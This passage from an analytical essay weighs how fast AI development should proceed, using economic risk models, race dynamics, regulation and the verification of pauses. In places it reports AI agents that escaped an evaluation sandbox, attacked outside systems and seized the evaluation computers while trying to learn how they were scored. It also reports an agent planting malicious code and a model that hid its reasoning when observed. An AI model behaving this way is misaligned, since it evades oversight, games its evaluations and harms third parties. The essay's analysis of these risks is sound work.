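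Christiano also thinks AI systems may soon be strong enough for such an attempt to succeed. By November, AI acceptably completed about 40% of the freelance jobs in one test, up from under 2% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The jobs take a person about ten hours each. Christiano believes AI advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and he fears the same could happen in AI research. He raised his estimate of the chance that automated research would produce sustained acceleration from even in September to about two in three by November, though he has little confidence in the data. If AI research became fully automated, he thinks six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in almost a decade.

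Mathematics may be a poor guide here because running an AI experiment, unlike checking a proof, takes a lot of chips and time and can give a misleading result. Christiano concedes in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that AI research is "messier" and more limited by computing power. But companies are putting far more effort and money into automating it.

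He wants to slow down now because he doubts that developers could stop later. If a company built a very dangerous system and then delayed its release, a spy or insider might steal the system or the methods for building it. The company would then be racing someone less careful. The company's tests might also fail to show when the danger had become serious. He would use the time gained by slowing down to improve security, government oversight and the ability to assess risk, so that a pause at the critical moment could work.

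This is a serious objection to Bostrom's plan of hurrying to a capable system and pausing just before launch, which assumes the developer can keep the system secure during the pause. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, agrees about the timing. When 80,000 Hours asked him when to slow down, he answered "Now" and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right date in the past. thezvi shares Christiano's fear of theft but thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up through their own work during a pause.

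The weakest step in the argument is the one from cheating on a test to taking over the world. An agent that wants a high score might stop once it has one. As thezvi points out, it might also decide that a larger attempt is too risky, or people might notice before the damage becomes irreversible. Christiano gives good reasons to think a takeover attempt is possible, but much less reason to put the chance of success at 50% rather than 10%.

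### Agents that reached outside systems

The best evidence for the first part of his argument is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it meant to keep cut off from the internet. The agents got out, tampered with OpenAI's internal systems and attacked Hugging Face. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a shared channel, and that about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work and shared what they learned. The agents also gained control of the computers that ran the evaluation, according to thezvi.

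According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the scoring worked.

Other cases were smaller, including one in September when an OpenAI system in training reached a public chatbot. Antena 3 reports that an agent based on Anthropic's Claude tried to put malicious code into an open-source software package during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

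These incidents show that current systems can pursue a goal in ways their developers forbade, that hundreds of copies can cooperate in doing so, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. They don't show how often this happens. A test of hacking skill gives agents the means and the encouragement to hack, so the rate could be far lower among agents that book flights or write reports.

They also don't show that the agents had ambitions beyond the test. Christiano thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome or try to seize control of everything. He says in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* that incidents so far have caused "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems behaving the same way might do irreversible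 damage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks losses of control by how much harm they do to how many people, and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The July attack was low on the first scale and fairly low on the second, but OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, and a superintelligence could do a great deal in that time.

How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how surprising they would be if AI were basically safe. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that superintelligence would try to take over, and thinks such incidents would be 90% likely in that case. If she thinks they would be 45% likely even if AI were safe, because new technology always has accidents, her estimate should rise to 18%. If she thinks they would be only 9% likely in a safe world, it should rise to 53%. Both assumptions are defensible, which is one reason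 the incidents didn't lead the experts to agree. No evidence can raise an estimate that starts at exactly zero. Prakash Narayanan told Shapira that he expects "way, way crazier" events than the Hugging Face attack and still rules out the death of all humans.

### Whether safety work is keeping up

Between July and September, OpenAI seems to have become better at noticing trouble. The company took a week to identify its agents after the July attack, but monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes in the September incident. This is only weak evidence of progress, because the September case was much simpler.

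There is also evidence that more time does not always lower the risk. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, even though OpenAI had more time to work on safety. In Bostrom's and Binder's models, launch risk falls each year because researchers keep working while nobody launches anything more dangerous. In reality, AI usually becomes more capable while that work is being done, and the new systems may undo the safety gains. More time therefore lowers the risk only if safety improves faster than the systems become dangerous.

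It is also becoming harder to tell whether a system is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that GPT-6 Astra recognized about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it somebody was reading. Researchers rely on that written reasoning, called the chain of thought, to see what a system is planning. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

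If AI models get better at recognizing tests, they can appear to become safer when they haven't. Suppose three successive models each break their rules in 10% of real tasks but never when they recognize a test. If the first recognizes none of the tests, the second half of them, and the third 90%, their measured rates of rule-breaking would be 10%, 5% and 1%. The developer would record a 90% improvement even though the third model is no safer than the first. Researchers could correct for this if they knew which tests each model had recognized, but that is harder to know when a model hides its reasoning.

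Many developers hope that AI will do the safety research. This would help if AI sped up safety research more than capability research. If it doubled the speed of both, each step in capability would come with the same amount of safety work, in half the time. Capability research may gain more, because it is easier to recognize a higher score on a hard test than to confirm that a system has no hidden aims. Christiano expects that people will soon find much of AI development too hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to check one another.

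Experts in alignment don't claim to have solved the problem. Christiano says nobody has yet shown that weaker models can reliably supervise stronger ones, or that reading a model's reasoning will keep working. He thinks training on human feedback, which he helped invent, will probably stop working at some point. His research institute is looking for an alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. Reed (2026) reports that Irving thinks the leading companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

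None of this evidence supports a rate of 10% a year over 1% or 30%, and the choice of rate can determine whether any delay is worthwhile in Bostrom's basic model.

### How faster growth could shorten the danger

Slowing down could be harmful if the danger comes mostly from spending too long at a risky stage of technology. Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, make this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their model, as in Jones's, people value safety more as they get richer, so they give up more of their income for it. Faster growth raises the yearly risk at first, but it lets people afford to reduce that risk sooner.

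The version of their formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the yearly risk of extinction depend on the size of the economy and on how much of it people give up for safety. In slightly simpler notation,

yearly risk = k × Y^ε × x^β,

where Y is total output and x is the share of it that people consume instead of giving it up to reduce risk. The exponent ε measures how much more dangerous a larger economy is, β measures how well safety spending works, and k sets the starting level.

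Suppose ε is 1, β is 3 and the risk starts at 0.1% a year, with no spending on safety.

| Output | Share consumed | Consumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.125% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.01% |

The risk rises while people spend everything on themselves and falls once they are rich enough to put safety first. Economists call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

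If the dangerous period lasts 100 years at an average risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of extinction during it is 39%. Growing twice as fast would shorten the period to 50 years and lower the chance to 22%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, since a constant yearly risk makes extinction nearly certain eventually. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise describes the tradeoff as more danger each year but fewer dangerous years. It also suggests that directing research toward safety for several years, instead of speeding up science in general, could be quite valuable if transformative AI might come soon.

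The argument holds only if safety spending is effective enough. If people keep consumption at its starting level and put all further growth into safety, x equals 1/Y and the risk is proportional to Y^(ε − β), so growth lowers the risk only if β is larger than ε. If β is smaller, growth adds danger faster than safety spending can reduce it, even when all the new wealth goes to safety.

People also have to act together. A company that gets all the profit from a dangerous system but bears only a tiny part of the risk to humanity has too little reason to spend on safety, however rich its shareholders are. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that people might not realize growth is dangerous until the values of transformative AI are fixed. It would then be too late to spend their money on safety.

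AI could also become dangerous before it makes society much richer. This matters because, in the growth model, a society spends more on safety as it gets richer. AI's hacking and research abilities have been improving much faster than it has been raising incomes, and the largest economic gains may be decades away.

Faster growth helps less if the danger comes from the advances themselves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress. Gan uses the terms state hazard, for the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and step hazard, for the danger of building a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Doubling the speed would change the 39% risk in the example as follows, under different assumptions.

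| Source of the danger | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Each year spent at a dangerous level | 39% | 22% |
| Each advance | 39% | 39% |
| Each advance, and twice as much if advances come twice as fast | 39% | 63% |

The risk of a superintelligence taking over immediately after launch is mostly a step hazard, meaning that it comes from the launch rather than building up over time. Moving faster reduces the background hazard but not the launch risk, and it raises the launch risk if developers have less time to test each new system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is therefore a good argument against stopping all technology at a dangerous level, but a weak one for rushing to superintelligence.

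### Setting a pace without knowing the rate

In a November 2026 paper, Gan considers two promises a regulator could make without knowing how productive safety research is. One is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. The other is a deadline, which limits how far development may fall behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival can't overtake. Gan uses figures from the AI Futures Project, which suggests a ceiling of 1% a month for each company and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if development at the frontier stopped.

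Risk can still add up under a 1% ceiling. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. If three companies did so independently, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be 59%.

In Gan's scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if researchers had learned nothing about safety, so they would have to halve its danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's chips devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so at most 30 months are available. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break its promise on either the ceiling or the deadline. Keeping both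 promises requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity, and in practice more, because the company also needs chips to develop the system.

Gan's plan is to do the safety work first and then develop at the normal pace. A company that waits may be able to catch up because its supply of chips keeps growing. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that normally uses half its chips for capability research could start a year late and follow the original schedule with an eighth of the chips it has by then, leaving the rest for safety work or customers.

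The version of the plan that works at the lowest research productivity cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose all service for the first two years and 13% of the service's value over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of safety work at the start is enough, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years. Knowing more accurately how productive the research is would therefore be worth a great deal to customers as well as to people worried about safety.

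The plan assumes that research on early systems still protects people from later ones. If safety work is useful mainly once a dangerous system exists, as in Bostrom's two-phase model, a long initial period of learning would waste much of the time. Gan allows research to become more productive later, but a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. The fall from 75% to 8%, like the figures in Gan's earlier paper, rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments. A regulator can't yet enforce the ceiling directly, because nobody can measure a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe.

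### What would measure the rate

The most direct measure would be the number of times agents exceed their instructions per million hours of work, but small changes would be hard to detect. With the same amount of work in both years, a developer would need about 50 incidents in the first year to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate had halved. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 1,500. Waiting for 1,500 attacks like the one on Hugging Face would be unacceptable, so researchers would have to count small violations, such as opening a file without permission. They would also need to compare systems doing similar work, since more capable agents usually get harder jobs and more access.

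Researchers could test how much safety knowledge carries over by applying last year's methods to this year's system before improving them. If a method prevented 80% of violations in the old system but only 40% in the new one, half its benefit would be lost in one generation. Gan's plan and Binder's long waits both depend on that loss being small.

To measure how well people can find hidden aims in AI systems, one team could train harmless ones into some systems and not others, and a second team could try to tell which systems have them. If the second team missed 20 of 50 hidden aims one year and 10 of 50 equally difficult ones the next, its miss rate would have halved. The researchers would have to make the cases harder as the systems improved, and a hidden aim planted on purpose might still be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

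None of these results would directly give the probability of a takeover. Small violations could become rarer while the chance of a large one stayed the same, particularly if systems learned to behave well until they had a real opportunity. Researchers could learn more by predicting how often the next system would deceive its testers or break its rules, and then checking. If their predictions held up through several large jumps in capability, people would have some reason to trust estimates for the next jump. If the predictions kept failing, more years of the same research would give little reason to expect a safer launch.

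The companies own most of the data. According to Infobae, Christiano complained that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data on how quickly AI was advancing, but couldn't publish what they found. An outside study of safety progress would need the same access, and permission to publish how many violations occurred and in how much work.

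## Whether anyone can set the pace

Bostrom, Binder and Jones all imagine one planner who chooses when to launch. In reality several companies and at least two governments make that choice, and each controls only its own speed. A company that waits for safer technology may lose the lead to a rival, and it still faces the danger from whatever the rival launches.

### Two developers in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner has chosen care s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Skill is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, skill affects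 who wins more than taking fewer precautions does. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team working alone would choose complete safety, because it has nobody to beat. Suppose instead that two teams compete, that neither knows how skilled either of them is, and that both have chosen care s. If one of them lowers its care by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the gain is (ε/µ) × es. But the team had an even chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, an expected loss of ε/2. Gain and loss are equal when

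s = µ/(2e).

With µ and e both at 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, half of what it would be if both chose complete safety. But neither will choose complete safety on its own, because a team facing a completely safe rival gains by being slightly less careful. The chance of disaster falls to zero if enmity drops to one half, and rises to 80% with five teams at full enmity.

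Knowing more about skill makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams at full enmity.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Neither team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a strong team that knows its rival is close behind. AI companies can test each other's released models, so the last column best matches their situation. But secrecy would not be a good remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it makes trust harder to build, and teams that trust each other can agree to stop cutting corners.

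The model probably exaggerates the temptation to be careless, because a careless team in it faces no penalty except a possible disaster. A real company whose agents conceal their mistakes also loses customers. But the model shows that a race can be very dangerous even if every team correctly understands the risk.

### Why companies race when all would prefer to slow down

Companies may even race toward something they expect to make them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed, where speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

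For example, suppose winning is worth 1 to a firm and a catastrophe is worth −2 to every firm. If two firms race, there is a 40% chance of catastrophe, and each firm expects 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.5. If one drops out, the chance of catastrophe falls to 30%, but the firm that dropped out can no longer win and expects −0.6. Each firm therefore stays in, although both would prefer that neither raced.

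Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances. Mergers, however, would leave fewer developers in control of advanced AI, which is a drawback for anyone worried about coups.

States have the same problem. The United States and China are accelerating their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe, even though investors facing great uncertainty usually do well to wait for more information. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this as a game in which each side tries to move before the other.

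*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds companies up. It uses the scenario from Gan's other papers, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and adds three companies competing for a commercial prize worth half of everything they have at stake. Arriving early makes a company more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

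Each company compares what it loses by waiting another month with the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the risk added up over all the months. If one rule slowed every company equally, they would lose only 0.25% to discounting for a month's delay, and a reduction of 0.25 points would justify it. A company deciding alone bears only a third of the danger it adds, so it needs three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. It would also lose part of its chance at the prize by waiting, which raises the reduction it needs by another 7.5 points. It therefore waits only if a month's delay lowers the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction that would justify the delay under the common rule.

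| Who decides | Computing power used for capability research | Development time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

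The common rule maximizes only the companies' own expected gains and doesn't count the harm to the public. Even so, three companies that could bind one another would take nearly six years instead of a year and a half. One company acting alone achieves much less. If it adopts the research share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves the risk high. If all three companies had to raise the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would put the other 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the risk to 4%.

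These figures have two large limitations. Gan leaves out the money companies earn from better models along the way. Counting that money would make a research share of 0.06% much less attractive. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and sets the strength of competition to produce that result, so the model can't show that competition is why companies move as fast as they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, competition for the prize explains less than half of the difference between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two ways of calculating it.

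Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each company would fully share the danger its research added to. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some results to themselves. The findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### How fast to let them go

A common rule has to specify a pace. In a 2024 paper, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argued that people should adopt a powerful technology gradually while still learning about its dangers, because some of the harm is irreversible.

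Suppose a new system has an 80% chance of being safe, and waiting a year would show whether it is. Using it during that year would earn one industry $1 billion if it is safe and do $10 billion of permanent damage if it isn't. The expected value of starting now is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, a loss of $1.2 billion, so the industry should wait. In another industry, where the gain would be the same but the damage only $2 billion, starting now gains $400 million on average. Adoption should therefore begin in industries where mistakes would do less damage, and spread to others if no evidence of danger appears.

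Private firms would move too fast. A firm that earns the whole $1 billion but bears only a tenth of the $10 billion in damage expects to gain $600 million by starting immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that people should sometimes adopt a more productive technology more slowly, because the damage it could do may grow with its productivity.

In the example, people learn about the danger just by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds that people can also learn by expanding the technology and seeing what happens. Some faults may appear only when millions of people use a system, and others only after enough time has passed. Expansion is risky because nobody can reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits.

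In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the public would. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology given its own evidence, and forbids the firm to go further. It adjusts the limit as new evidence arrives.

The speed limit stops a firm from going faster but lets it go slower. A firm that slows down may have seen a worrying test result that the regulator hasn't. Because the firm cares less about harm than the public does, anything that makes the firm cautious should make the public cautious too, so the regulator has no reason to push it forward. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case, given how little the regulator knows about the firm, and that among policies with an equally good worst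 case, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

The proofs assume one firm and a regulator that can measure how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit. If the regulator has authority in only one of several countries, the firm's foreign rivals can ignore the limit.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something similar. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want common limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each one. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

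The proposal would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI has published changes in its models' scores, but outsiders can't verify the figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its systems became much more capable. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

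### What the steps taken in 2026 required

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In Gan's model, such a promise is hard to keep unless rivals make it too, because the company bears the burden of the delay but gets only part of the added safety.

In June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Because the order only encourages this, developers can refuse, and early access doesn't by itself give the government the power to stop a release.

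OpenAI went further on its own in August, when it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The second pause followed the September incident, which The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces to a configuration error.

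That pause was short. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, but didn't announce this until 23 October. The company had used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found problems including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

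OpenAI also built a system called Control Room, which can stop any research run within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks requests to the models until it works again. The system makes a future pause easier to carry out, but OpenAI still decides when to begin and end one.

InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI said that its own pause hurt its competitive position, and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. So both companies slowed down without an agreement to do so. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the race models, but only for delays of weeks, since a company would find it much harder to accept a delay of a year.

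Six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

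The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text acknowledges that turning the steps into law may make sense later. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish audit results. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as before. But Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits work, and an audit that found a serious fault could persuade a board to stop.

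OpenAI linked its next step to the accord. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to check whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

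Governments have made weaker commitments to each other. The United States and China agreed in September to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, among others). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ even over the dialogue's name. Neither quoted text limits what either country may build. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks in Shenzhen were to cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgment in control. Warning each other about incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it wouldn't slow either country's AI development.

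A company can take some useful steps without waiting for such agreements. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that a laboratory publish a record of its decisions and of who has the power to make them. The laboratory would give up little by doing this because it wouldn't have to slow down or reveal its technology, but for the same reason, publishing the record would do little to slow anyone else.

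### Whether restraint hands the lead to a rival

A country that slows down can keep its lead for longer than it might seem. A country that is behind makes much of its progress by copying, and as it catches up with a rival that has stopped, it has less left to copy. This weakens the usual argument against slowing down, that a less careful country will take the lead, though the argument still has some force.

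Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for this. Let G be the leader's advantage, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

Suppose the follower is 40 points behind the leader. Each month it gains one point from its own research and closes a tenth of the remaining gap by copying. It gains five points in the first month, so the leader appears to be eight months ahead. But copying adds less as the gap shrinks, so the follower needs about 16 months to catch up.

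In Gan's full scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Scher and colleagues estimated about six months for a Chinese company. The two estimates are compatible if they rest on different beliefs about copying, since Gan's follower would need only six months if it kept pace entirely through its own research. The 12 months is one of the model's inputs, so the model can explain how catching up could take that long but is not evidence that it would.

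If it is right, the leader could pause for up to a year without losing its place. A 12-month pause by the leader alone would lower the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries paused. But this assumes that the danger ends everywhere as soon as the first country finishes developing its AI, perhaps because it can then defend against other countries' AI. If the follower's system remains dangerous until its development is complete, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

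The way a country slows down also matters. In the scenario, the monthly ceiling on risk that looked promising for one company raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97% when a foreign rival keeps racing. The ceiling causes most of its delay near the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to reach the same stage with less safety work. To avoid this, the leader could slow down earlier or protect its research better. Halving the rate of copying would give it almost three more months, and using them to extend its pause would lower the worldwide risk to about 18%.

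Keeping the lead is not enough to make the world safe. In Gan's scenario, the leader could cut capability research to 0.85% of its computing power and still finish first, but the worldwide risk would be 72% because the follower would still be racing. A long slowdown therefore requires the follower to slow down too.

### Checking that the rival has slowed down

Countries have made agreements like this before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while remaining enemies, and negotiated over how to check each other's compliance. Inspectors for an AI agreement could count chips, audit data centers and examine records of training runs.

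Gan assigns values to four outcomes to see how good the inspections must be. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival catches it in time and restarts its own program, both get 1.0. If a cheater has a probability q of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is no better than complying when q is at least 32%. Inspections that miss two-thirds of secret programs could therefore deter cheating, though they wouldn't protect a country whose rival cheated anyway.

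Finding a secret program gets harder as the pause goes on, because companies keep installing chips. A program that starts later advances faster, so inspectors have less time to find it. In the table, the gain from cooperating is 1.5, the value of a joint pause minus the value of a race.

| Months into the pause | Time for a secret program to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Gain from cooperating |
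|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After almost 19 months, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. If they cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, it could never start. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend the original agreement to about 25 months, because it would make cooperation safer and more valuable.

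Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would be possible at the original inspection cost. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. Such a pause would need much cheaper inspections than the example assumes, or limits on new chips as well as on training. Limits on chips would help because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

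The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and on what cheating achieves. In the example, a country that cheats and overtakes during the pause still doesn't reach the final stage first, because the original leader restarts and passes it. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because a country can use it for a cyberattack. Gan counts only the financial cost of inspections, but a government may also refuse them because inspectors able to verify a data center might learn its secrets.

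The threat to resume racing must also be believable. If a race would probably destroy both countries, a country that caught its rival cheating might prefer to keep waiting, and a rival that expected this would have little reason to comply. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk instead of the example's lower one, no amount of inspection can deter cheating for the first six months. After that, safety research done during the pause makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but at the original inspection cost the agreement would hold only until the tenth month.
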